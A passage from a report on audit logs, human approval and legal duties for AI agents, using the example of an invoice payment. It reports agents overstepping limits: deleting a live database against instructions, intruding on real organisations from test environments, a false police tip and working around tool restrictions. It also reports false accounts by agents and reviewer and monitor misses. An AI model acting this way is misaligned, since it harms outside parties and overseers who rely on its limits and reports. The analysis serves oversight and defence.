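| OpenTelemetry's generative-AI conventions | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Shah and Kathrotia's records, checked by ordinary code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| The same records, with checks by a model as well | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry data contained no lasting record of approvals, so the checks flagged many approved actions. Kekatos and colleagues' monitor had the same problem. Ordinary code missed cases where a summary lost a restriction by rewording it. A model found most of these, but each check adds a model call.

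Shah and Kathrotia also removed groups of fields to test how accurately a fault could be located from the remaining records. Accuracy fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the links between inputs and outputs, to 65.0% without the approval and saved-state identifiers, and to 83.3% without the records of what summaries changed. An auditor also needs the links between inputs and outputs to find the source of a wrong account number.

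Shah and Kathrotia injected the kinds of fault that their records were designed to catch, so the 98.3% detection rate shows that the design works as intended. It doesn't show that the records would explain 98.3% of failures in a real company. The comparison also depends on the mix of faults, because a simple tool log would probably have done much better if most of them had been unauthorized tool calls.

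### Storage and privacy

Creating these records takes little time. The median time was between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight kinds of transfer, and 81.6 microseconds for summaries, where the software has to compare the text before and after. The average record was 524 bytes. A run with a thousand records needs about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would need about half a terabyte.

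These figures leave out most of the full text. Screenshots take up far more space, from hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes per thousand transfers. A company can save some space by keeping only the relevant part of each screen, but must then decide in advance what an auditor might need.

A complete log of Dana's payment would also contain the supplier's bank details and possibly private messages from the same inbox. Shah and Kathrotia suggest putting keyed hashes of the identifiers in the main log and keeping the full text in a separate store with restricted access. Because the hashes depend on a secret key, an outsider can't use them to test guesses at an account number. Staff can still see that two entries concern the same account without learning the number. An auditor with permission can read the full text and use its hash to confirm that nobody has changed it.

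The Flight Recorder can also encrypt each event with a separate key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys, which can't decrypt the rest. But the recorder derives all the keys in a batch from one batch key, so anyone who obtains that key, for instance through a court order, can read the whole batch. Deleting an event's individual key doesn't make the event permanently unreadable, because anyone with the batch key can recreate the deleted key.

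Restricted access can make it harder for Dana to defend herself, because the company decides who may read the evidence. She should at least get her own signed copy of each approval. The company also needs a backup of the restricted store.

### Auditing Dana's payment

Suppose that in June 2027 an auditor asks whether Dana approved the payment to Harbor Paper. With the records described above, the auditor could proceed as follows:

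1. **Start with the payment service's record**, which Dana's company doesn't control. It shows that the service accepted a payment of $500 to the account ending 4821 at 10:18 on Wednesday 2 December, and it includes the idempotency key.
2. **Connect the logs.** The key leads to the harness's payment request. The shared identifier leads from there to Dana's approval, the second model and the bank lookup. The auditor also corrects for any difference between the systems' clocks.
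3. **Check for tampering** by recalculating the hashes and comparing the batch roots with copies held outside the company. If some batches don't match, the auditor needs other evidence for the events in them.
4. **Compare the approval with the payment.** The hash of the request Dana approved should match the hash of the request the harness sent. The auditor also checks how Dana logged in, what she saw and whether she was within her signing limit.
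5. **Check that the approval was in force.** The service accepted the payment after 10:14 on Wednesday and before 17:00 on Friday. The log should show no earlier withdrawal, and the invoice should still have been unpaid and undisputed.
6. **Count attempts and payments separately.** Two requests with the same key and one completed payment are consistent with Dana's limit. Two completed payments aren't.
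7. **Trace the account number** to the bank register's reply, and check that this reply belongs to a lookup the second model made. If the number came from an old invoice, the auditor should ask whether Dana saw that source when she approved.
8. **Look for payments outside the log** by asking the payment service for every payment it made for the company in that period. Any payment that the harness didn't record may have bypassed its checks.

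The auditor should answer each question with "yes", "no" or "the records don't show". If the login record is missing, for example, the auditor can say that the payment matched an approval in Dana's name and arrived before the deadline, but not that Dana was the person who clicked.

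## Deployed systems: how people approve, and what incidents show

Good records let an auditor prove that Dana approved a payment, but not that she read the screen before clicking. The clearest measurements of how people answer approval requests come from programmers, whose coding agents may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

### How often people say yes

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Both figures come from real use, but Anthropic doesn't state how many requests they cover.

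A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are probably for harmless routine commands that should be approved. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they evidently read some requests, although they may have rejected those plans only because they preferred a different approach.

To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did no harm, and the testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

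Dana might do better than the testers, who had no projects of their own at stake, and an invoice is easier for a finance officer to judge than a shell command is for many programmers. Anthropic published the result in the post that announced automatic approval as the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Still, 13.6% is far below what a company would want from a reviewer, and the decline over a session fits the idea that people stop reading.

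In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission request. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests switched off.

### What a named approver proves

These results allow a rough estimate of how much an auditor can learn from an approval. If people approve 97% of ordinary requests and 86.4% of dangerous ones, knowing that a command was approved lowers the odds that it was dangerous by only about 11%. If the approver has already answered 50 requests, the reduction is about 2%. The estimate combines data from real users and paid testers, so it shows only the approximate size of the problem.

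Dana's approval still shows that a person with the authority to pay had a chance to stop the payment, and the auditor can see from it whom to ask. It doesn't show that she checked the account number against anything.

The company could store how long the screen was open before the approver clicked, how many requests she had answered that day and how many she had refused. If she spent two seconds on the last of 60 requests, she probably didn't read it. A long delay is weaker evidence that she did read it, because she may have been away from her desk. Staff who know the company measures their reading time may also just wait before clicking.

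### Fewer requests and standing rules

The simplest remedy is to ask less often. In auto mode, described below, Claude Code reads files and edits those inside the project without asking, because reading changes nothing and developers can review or undo edits with their usual tools. Since people reject plans at a higher rate, presenting related steps as one decision may also help. For Dana, this could mean one screen showing the week's invoices, with any supplier whose account has changed listed at the top. Anthropic's experiment didn't test grouped requests, so it's unclear how many more of the dangerous ones people would catch.

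Standing rules remove approval requests entirely, but people tend to write them too broadly. Anthropic found that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules allowing programs such as Python. Allowing every Python script is nearly as broad, because a script can run any other command.

Permission rules can also come from someone other than the user, because a downloaded project may include its own settings file. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a 2026 study of design decisions in agent software, describes three ways to treat such a file. The harness can merge the project's rules with the user's, which lets the project grant itself permissions. It can accept wider permissions only from the user's own files, which is safer but produces more approval requests. Or it can accept the project's rules once the user has marked the folder as trusted. Prohibitions should override permissions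 in every case.

If a standing rule lets a payment through, the log should identify the rule, its author and its date instead of listing Dana as the approver.

### Review by a second model

Auto mode replaces most permission requests with a review by a language model. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. As Anthropic described it in March, the process has four steps:

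1. The harness lets through reads, edits inside the project and anything that a narrow user rule allows. It ignores broad rules, such as one that allows all Python scripts.
2. For any other action, the reviewing model gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If that answer is to block, the model considers the same information again, this time reasoning in writing, and makes the final decision.
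4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the user.

On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees, the quick answer alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the full process, with the second look, blocked 0.4%. But the full process also let through more of the dangerous actions. The table shows how many it missed in several tests. Anthropic changed the system between March and August, so the rows don't all describe the same version.

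| Test | Dangerous actions | Share that auto mode let through |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions by agents that exceeded what the user wanted | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send out private data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | Not published | 7% |

The first row is the most realistic, but it covers only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. A finance agent could make the same mistake if Dana wrote "deal with Harbor Paper". An approval record would let the reviewer look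 up what she had approved instead of inferring it from conversation.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' replies. This prevents persuasive explanations from the agent, or text planted in a web page, from leading the reviewer to a bad decision. But the reviewer also can't tell whether the agent looked up an identifier or made it up. For Dana's invoice, the reviewer would see the account number in the payment call but not the bank register's reply.

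When one agent hands a task to another, the second agent receives its instructions as a user message, so every task looks as if a user had authorized it. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the handover, while it can still compare the task with the user's own words. When the second agent finishes, the reviewer checks everything that agent did and adds a warning to the results if necessary.

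In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. People might catch more of what auto mode misses if they saw only a few requests a day, but the study didn't test that.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work.

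In another test, the company Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in material that agents read. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A company that uses a model to review payments should record which model made each decision, which version of the rules it applied and what information it had. The log should never list the model's decisions under Dana's name.

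### What agent frameworks check by default

Some frameworks lose approved work when they resume it, but a more basic gap is that many don't check permission for each call. For *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the public source code of three products for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the values in a particular call are permitted.

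When an agent built with LangChain calls a payment tool, the framework checks that the tool exists and usually that the arguments have the right format, then runs the tool. An attacker's account number passes these checks if it has the right format. In Zuvic's demonstration, which used a simulated merchant and a fixed model output, LangChain carried out a change that redirected payouts to an attacker's account.

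Zuvic then put a checking program called ScopeGate in front of the tool. It applies the operator's written policy in this order:

- The tool must be on the operator's list.
- Restricted arguments, such as the account, must have permitted values.
- The amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
- Calls that need an idempotency key must have one.

Any failure or error blocks the call. In tests, ScopeGate refused the redirected payout, all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and 29 more attempts by a model that could read the reasons for each refusal. The tests also exposed a bug in an early version, which accepted "not a number" as an amount because that value never counts as greater than a ceiling.

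ScopeGate wouldn't enforce Dana's approval by itself. The published rules require an idempotency key but don't check that a retry reuses the original key. The operator's list specifies which accounts are acceptable in general, so a company would still need to compare each payment with an approval record.

The risk from the missing check depends partly on the model. In a related test of 27 models, the cheaper models that companies might use for high-volume work attempted the attacker's action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the most capable models. The test prevented these attempts from having any real effect.

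Zuvic doesn't describe the gap as a security flaw in the products, because developers can add their own checks or a human approval step. The audit covers particular versions of the public code, not Stripe's servers, which may check more. It shows that a company doesn't get per-call authorization just by choosing one of these frameworks, but it didn't measure how many companies have failed to add it.

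### Rules that nothing enforces

Developers often state limits in a text file that the agent reads when it starts, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md. Rules that a setting could also enforce look the same in the file as rules that no setting could. For example, a setting can enforce "never run npm publish" by blocking that command, which releases software to the public, but none can enforce "never put customer secrets in logs", because no setting can recognise a secret.

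*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how often such rules have a matching control. The study took 481 public CLAUDE.md files from a GitHub search. Software extracted 4,661 passages containing words such as "must" or "never", and a language model classified 870 of them as security rules. Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180 passages. Under the strictest standard, which required a built-in control to cover the whole rule, 4.4% of the security rules had a match (confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). Under looser standards, up to about 16% did.

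Rules about approval seem especially hard to match. One file contained the rule "never merge to main, only the user does that", which forbids the agent from adding changes to the main version of the code. A setting can block every merge, but it can't allow only the merges the user has asked for. By the model's labels, 6.9% of the rules about authorization and approval had a match, compared with 31.5% of those about destructive commands. This comparison is tentative because human labels agreed only moderately with the model's about the rules' categories.

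The other rules may still be protected, because Yan didn't count small programs that developers can add to check each action, or controls outside Claude Code. A separate reading of 50 complete files also found that the extraction missed about a third of the security rules.

A written rule can still influence the agent. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared a rules file with an enforced gate on shipped coding agents, using a design fixed before testing. One agent, OpenCode, sent an access token it had found to a service in all five runs without the file and in none of the runs with it. But the file's effect varied by agent. With the gate in place, agents tried to get past it in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked every attempt. A company can therefore use the file to reduce bad requests, but it needs the gate to block the rest.

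A log that an agent's tools can change may also mislead the agent. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three command-line agents by adding a forged entry to the log and resuming the session. All three loaded the entry as a message from the user. An attacker could use such an entry to tell an agent that Dana had approved a payment, though the entry wouldn't fool a payment service that checks her approval record separately.

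### Approval checks from Microsoft and Google

Large vendors are beginning to offer checks outside the agent. According to *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit specifies a protocol that ties each approval to one action and blocks the action if the approval process fails.

Google's semantic governance policies, still in preview, use a language model to check each proposed tool call against what the user asked for and against company rules written in plain language (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*). If the call fails either check, it doesn't run and the agent receives a denial message.

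In Google's example, a finance team's agent is allowed to send unreleased results only to addresses within the company. The judge allows an email to the financial controller and blocks one to an outside investor. If instructions hidden in a document lead the agent to try to delete draft files, the judge blocks that too, because the user never asked for it.

Google's logging service records the judge's verdicts and reasons. For Dana's invoice, the log would show that a model classified the payment as consistent with her request. This would help explain why the system allowed the payment, but it wouldn't record her approval. The judge uses the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, so it can apply a fact such as a deadline only if someone has included it there. Google warns that verdicts may vary and recommends a trial period in which the judge records verdicts without blocking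 anything.

The judge also doesn't check streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it writes them. An auditor who finds no verdict for a payment should find out whether the response was streamed before concluding that someone deleted the entry.

### A permit system that approved broken code

A system can enforce its approval step and still check the wrong thing. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a permit system for coding agents working on Zabriskie, an app for music fans. Every proposed change needed a permit file that stated the change's scope and risk and pointed to evidence that the tests had passed. Automated checks rejected changes without a valid permit.

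Nine times, agents skipped the permit, filed a broken one or went around the system. Meiklejohn added sentences to the agents' instructions, then added a script that would stop an agent from submitting work without a permit. But someone had to install the script on each copy of the code, and the agents had no reason to. A later version generated a new evidence file with every submission and then rejected the submission because a file had changed, so nobody could submit anything.

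Once the permits were in order, an agent added a small animation to the app with a permit and passing tests, and the change made every page blank during a live concert. The tests had checked the page while it was loading, before the error occurred. Meiklejohn had to undo three releases by hand, because a normal correction would have needed a permit and about ten minutes of checks.

This is one developer's account of one project, but both faults could easily occur in a payment system. A form can show that Dana approved an invoice even if nobody checked that the goods arrived. A system that blocks unapproved payments also needs a faster route for stopping or reversing one, with its own record of who used it. Meiklejohn adds that most of the failed fixes came from Claude and that he approved them himself. The log would correctly name him as the reviewer, even though he says he mistook a sentence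 in a file for a real constraint each time.

### Incidents in which agents exceeded their permission

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported in July 2025 that Replit's coding agent had deleted his project's live database after he had told it to change nothing. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. His instruction was only text in the model's input, so it didn't prevent the deletion.

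The 2026 incidents below come mostly from tests at or for Anthropic. The table gives them in general terms.

| Incident | What people had permitted | Boundary crossed | What the records showed | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three intrusions into real organisations' systems | Attacks on a simulated network | From the test environment to the internet, which a mistake had left open | Full transcripts of the agents' actions | 24 July 2026; the earliest intrusions were in April |
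| A fourth intrusion | Attacks on a simulated network | The same | Full transcript, in a set that the first search missed | August, about seven months later |
| Test by the UK AI Security Institute | An attack on a simulated network, with internet access switched on | The intended limits of the test | Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs | The institute published its report on 4 August |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages | From practising on a page to submitting a real form | The tip, marked as spam | The police learned of it 81 days later, from Anthropic |

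Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three intrusions. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access. Both Anthropic and the company that built the tests believed this, but a configuration mistake that neither had noticed gave the models access. The prompts also didn't list the systems that the models were allowed to attack. The permission therefore had no clear scope, and nothing at the boundary of the test environment enforced the intended limit.

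In the most serious case, a model entered a real company's systems because the company had the same name as the fictional target. The model obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data. Another model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems before the hosting site removed it about an hour later.

Complete transcripts of the three incidents had existed for months before anyone noticed what they contained. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test, and identified the incidents the next day among 141,006 runs.

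### When the record contains the model's explanation

The transcripts also contained the models' reasoning, which at first misled the investigators. In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, and acknowledged that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

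The researchers tested the explanation for Claude Mythos 5, which had published the malicious package. They showed each tool reply from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the conversation. The copies judged that 79% of the replies came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in about 1% of cases. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence with a bias towards continuing the task, and had acted recklessly.

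Anthropic also tested monitoring software that reads models' reasoning after the event. The software missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. The auto mode reviewer, which doesn't see the reasoning, would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic examined in detail. Both results support Silverlock's advice not to treat an agent's own account as authoritative.

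Another test shows that a written limit can become less effective within a few turns. When the researchers inserted a reminder to leave any system outside the task alone, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When it had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. If Dana tells an agent on Wednesday to pay only one account, the harness shouldn't depend on the model giving that instruction the same weight on Friday.

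The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately switched on the internet access involved in its incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), so the incident can't be blamed on an open connection that nobody knew about. Permission to use the internet for a test doesn't include permission to affect the people and organisations on it, and the network connection alone couldn't set that limit.

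### The false police tip

Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, submitted the false tip on 18 July 2026. Its task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form and indicated it might have information about a case.

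Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to them. The task had covered a broad class of actions, and most example tasks on a web page are harmless. A rule requiring a person's approval before the agent submitted any form would have separated reading a page from sending something to the page's owner.

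The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. In others, models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and described most of the behaviour as persistence, in which a model that can't finish its task works around a restriction instead of stopping.

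### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

The rate of six runs in 141,006 can't be applied to ordinary agents, because the models were performing hacking tests without the safeguards of released products, which makes harm more likely than in normal use. On the other hand, the first search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity, although both scans may have missed some.

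Anthropic appears so often because it searched its records and published the results. A company that keeps no transcripts, or never reads them, would have nothing to report, so we can't tell from these cases whose agents are safest. Anthropic also decided which cases to publish and how serious to call them, and it withheld details to protect the organisations involved. It has given METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to investigate the four intrusions, which should provide a partial check. Cases where an approval step prevented harm rarely become public, although Anthropic describes three from its own offices, including one where auto mode stopped an agent from shutting down hundreds of processors that were being used for training.

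The cases are better evidence about who notices. The two victim organisations that Anthropic had reached by its July report hadn't detected the intrusions, and the Philadelphia police didn't know about the tip. In each case, the recipient had some trace of the request but no reason to connect it with an AI agent. If agents had to identify the company running them in each request, a recipient who noticed something odd would at least know whom to contact.

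## Laws and standards: who must keep records

None of the main laws and standards on AI requires a record as full as Dana's, with an approver, a scope, an expiry and a use limit. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, because it will make some companies keep logs of what their AI systems do. As of December 2026, those rules don't apply to anyone yet, and when they do, they probably won't cover an agent that only pays invoices.

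### Logging and oversight in the EU AI Act

The Act divides record-keeping duties for "high-risk" systems between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer uses it. For Dana's invoice, the provider would be the software company that sells the accounts-payable agent, and the deployer her employer.

| Article | Who it binds | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
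| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Build the system so that people can understand, override and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

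The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current wording of Article 12, which requires records of events that help identify risks, monitor the product after its sale and monitor its use. For most systems, it doesn't specify which fields the records must contain, so a log of tool calls, times and errors might satisfy it without showing that anyone approved a payment.

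The EU AI Act requires logs to name human reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

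Article 14 requires that the people in charge be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, halt the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It doesn't require a person to approve each action. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command that they could have refused, so a working "stop" button is weak evidence of oversight.

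The European Commission's *Article 26*, an official page on deployers' duties, adds that the people overseeing the system need training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep only the logs "under their control", but an agent's logs are usually spread over several companies. The provider may hold the harness log, Dana's employer the chat log and a bank the payment log. The articles don't require anyone to link these logs, so the shared identifier an auditor needs to match them is optional.

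Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but the logs for only six months. An authority might therefore be able to read how an agent was supposed to record its actions years after the company had deleted the records.

### Which agents fall outside the high-risk category

Apart from AI in certain regulated products, a system is high-risk only if its intended purpose appears in Annex III of the Act. The annex lists specific uses in eight areas, including employment, policing and essential services. For example, it includes agents that score a person's creditworthiness but not those that assess only companies. Paying suppliers isn't on the list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats the list as exhaustive until the Commission formally changes it.

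A provider can't take a listed system out of the high-risk category just by adding an approval step, because human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose. The step may help show that the system qualifies for an exemption, such as the one for narrow procedural tasks. Dividing the work among several agents doesn't take it out of the category either. If their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, the European Commission would assess them as one system.

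General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under the draft, if a provider markets a system for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose and classify it as high-risk. A line in the terms of service excluding recruitment wouldn't be enough if the advertising showed the agent ranking job applicants. On that reading, Dana's employer could have duties under Article 26 because of how the provider advertises the agent, even if the company uses it only for invoices.

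The company could also take on a provider's duties by changing an agent's intended purpose, for example by using an invoice agent to screen job applicants. The guidelines that the Commission published for consultation in May aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The new dates apply to Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26.

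A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A hiring agent sold in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt indefinitely, but if it is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers have until August 2030 to comply. Companies update agents often, so the exemption will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change.

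### How long a company may keep the logs

The six-month minimum would be too short for Dana's payment. Logs from 2 December 2026 could disappear on 2 June 2027, perhaps weeks before the auditor arrives. A supplier can also sue over an unpaid invoice years later.

But a company in the EU can't keep everything. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires it to collect no more personal data than it needs for its purpose, and to keep that data in identifiable form no longer than necessary. An approval record is personal data about Dana, and it may include her login and how long she looked at the screen. The AI Act's six-month minimum doesn't apply where data-protection law provides otherwise. For an agent outside the high-risk category, the company can't rely on that minimum and needs another justification for keeping the record, such as defending itself against legal claims.

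It would be sensible for the company to keep different parts of the record for different lengths of time. It could keep Dana's approval, the payment request and the receipt for as long as someone could dispute the payment. It could delete the surrounding emails much sooner, and the measurements of her reading time sooner still. Shah and Kathrotia's design makes this practical because it stores the full text separately from the hashes, so the company can delete a message without breaking the chain. The remaining hashes may still count as personal data while the company has the key that connects them to people.

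The GDPR may also help Dana more than the AI Act does. Under the GDPR, she can ask her employer for the personal data it holds about her, including her approvals. Article 21 of the AI Act lets authorities demand logs from a provider, but it doesn't give the person who approved an action a right to a copy.

### State laws on large AI developers

The new American state laws regulate the companies that build the most powerful models, and they deal with much larger harms than a mistaken payment.

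California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November that the act allows 72 hours for incident reports and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

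None of these laws requires Dana's employer to record her approval. The employer uses a model but doesn't train one, and two payments of $500 wouldn't be a critical safety incident. Incident reports describe events the developer has already noticed, and audits examine how the developer manages its risks. A developer could comply fully while its customers' agents kept no approval records. California's reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so it puts little pressure on a company that never reads its logs.

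### Whose act is an agent's act?

American contract law deals more directly with who is bound by an agent's actions. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. The act defines an electronic agent as a program that acts wholly or partly on its own, without a person's review. Its drafters had simpler software in mind, but in their official commentary they anticipated programs that might one day act autonomously.

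Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person". Anyone can prove this in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure worked. The commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool, so the agent's actions count as those of the person using it. Under section 14, two agents can form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed the terms.

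If the agent orders paper from Harbor Paper, the order therefore probably binds Dana's employer, whether or not Dana approved it. "Person" in UETA includes companies, and these sections don't require identifying the employee who clicked. Proof that nobody approved the order might help the employer discipline staff or bring a claim against the agent's provider, but it is much less likely to release the employer from the contract.

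Records matter more under the rules on errors. Under section 10, if both sides agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one followed it, the side that followed it can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs many business transfers through banks, has a similar rule that expressly covers duplicate payment orders. If Dana's employer and its bank agreed to use idempotency keys as their error check, and the bank ignored a repeated key, the employer might not have to bear the second $500. To prove it, the employer would need a log showing that both requests carried the same key.

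New York hasn't adopted UETA, and the time zone in Dana's approval record suggests her company is there. The federal E-SIGN Act still protects contracts made through electronic agents as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but other law determines whether the action is attributable.

The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal entity for AI agents, the "A-corp", through which they would do business. An agent would present a credential signed with its private key, and the other side would check it against a public registry, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. Harbor Paper could then identify the entity it was dealing with, but Dana's employer would still need its own record of what she approved.

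### Guidance and standards in progress

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical guidance that many companies follow voluntarily. In February 2026 it published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software agents, which set no requirements but asked for comments on how to identify agents, delegate authority to them and log what they do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) finds that NIST's work doesn't yet let an outside company check whether an agent is acting within the authority its principal gave it. The same is true of a Vietnamese draft law that would give software electronic identities linked to its owner or manager.

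Singapore's government published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what agents can access, give them identities, and decide in advance when a person must approve an action. These recommendations fit Dana's case better than anything in the AI Act, but they are voluntary.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI. One of its controls is to decide when to record event logs, and to record them at least while the system is in use. Companies can seek certification against the standard, but it doesn't specify an approval record. ISO/IEC 24970, a more detailed standard on logging by AI systems, reached the public-draft stage in 2025.

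Such standards will matter more once the AI Act applies. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. For now, providers have only the general wording of Article 12 to work out what an adequate log contains.

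### China's identity system for agents

China has built the most ambitious system for connecting agents to people. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) described it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* before its public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026. Several of them work for organisations that run the system, and they report no data from actual use.

The system links each agent to a verified person or company without revealing that identity to the businesses the agent deals with. For an individual, it works like this:

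1. The person proves their identity to a service of the Ministry of Public Security, which includes a face check. The ministry gives the State Information Center, another government body, a reference number but no name.
2. The person registers an agent's public key with the Center, which issues a credential stating that a verified person stands behind the agent.
3. When the agent calls a service that demands accountability, it creates a fresh proof from this credential. The service checks the proof and keeps it.
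4. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority can order the Center to hand over the reference number, and then order the ministry to reveal whose number it is.

The ministry knows the person's name and the Center knows the agent, but neither knows both, so neither can identify the person alone. A thief who copied one database could not link the name to the agent either.

He and colleagues acknowledge that this protection depends on institutions rather than mathematics. Both bodies belong to the same state, and if an authority had no good reason to compel both, no technical control would stop it. Each body can log its own step, but nobody can combine the logs into a full audit of who identified whom, and the person identified isn't told. A victim can't trace an agent privately and has to persuade the authorities to do it.

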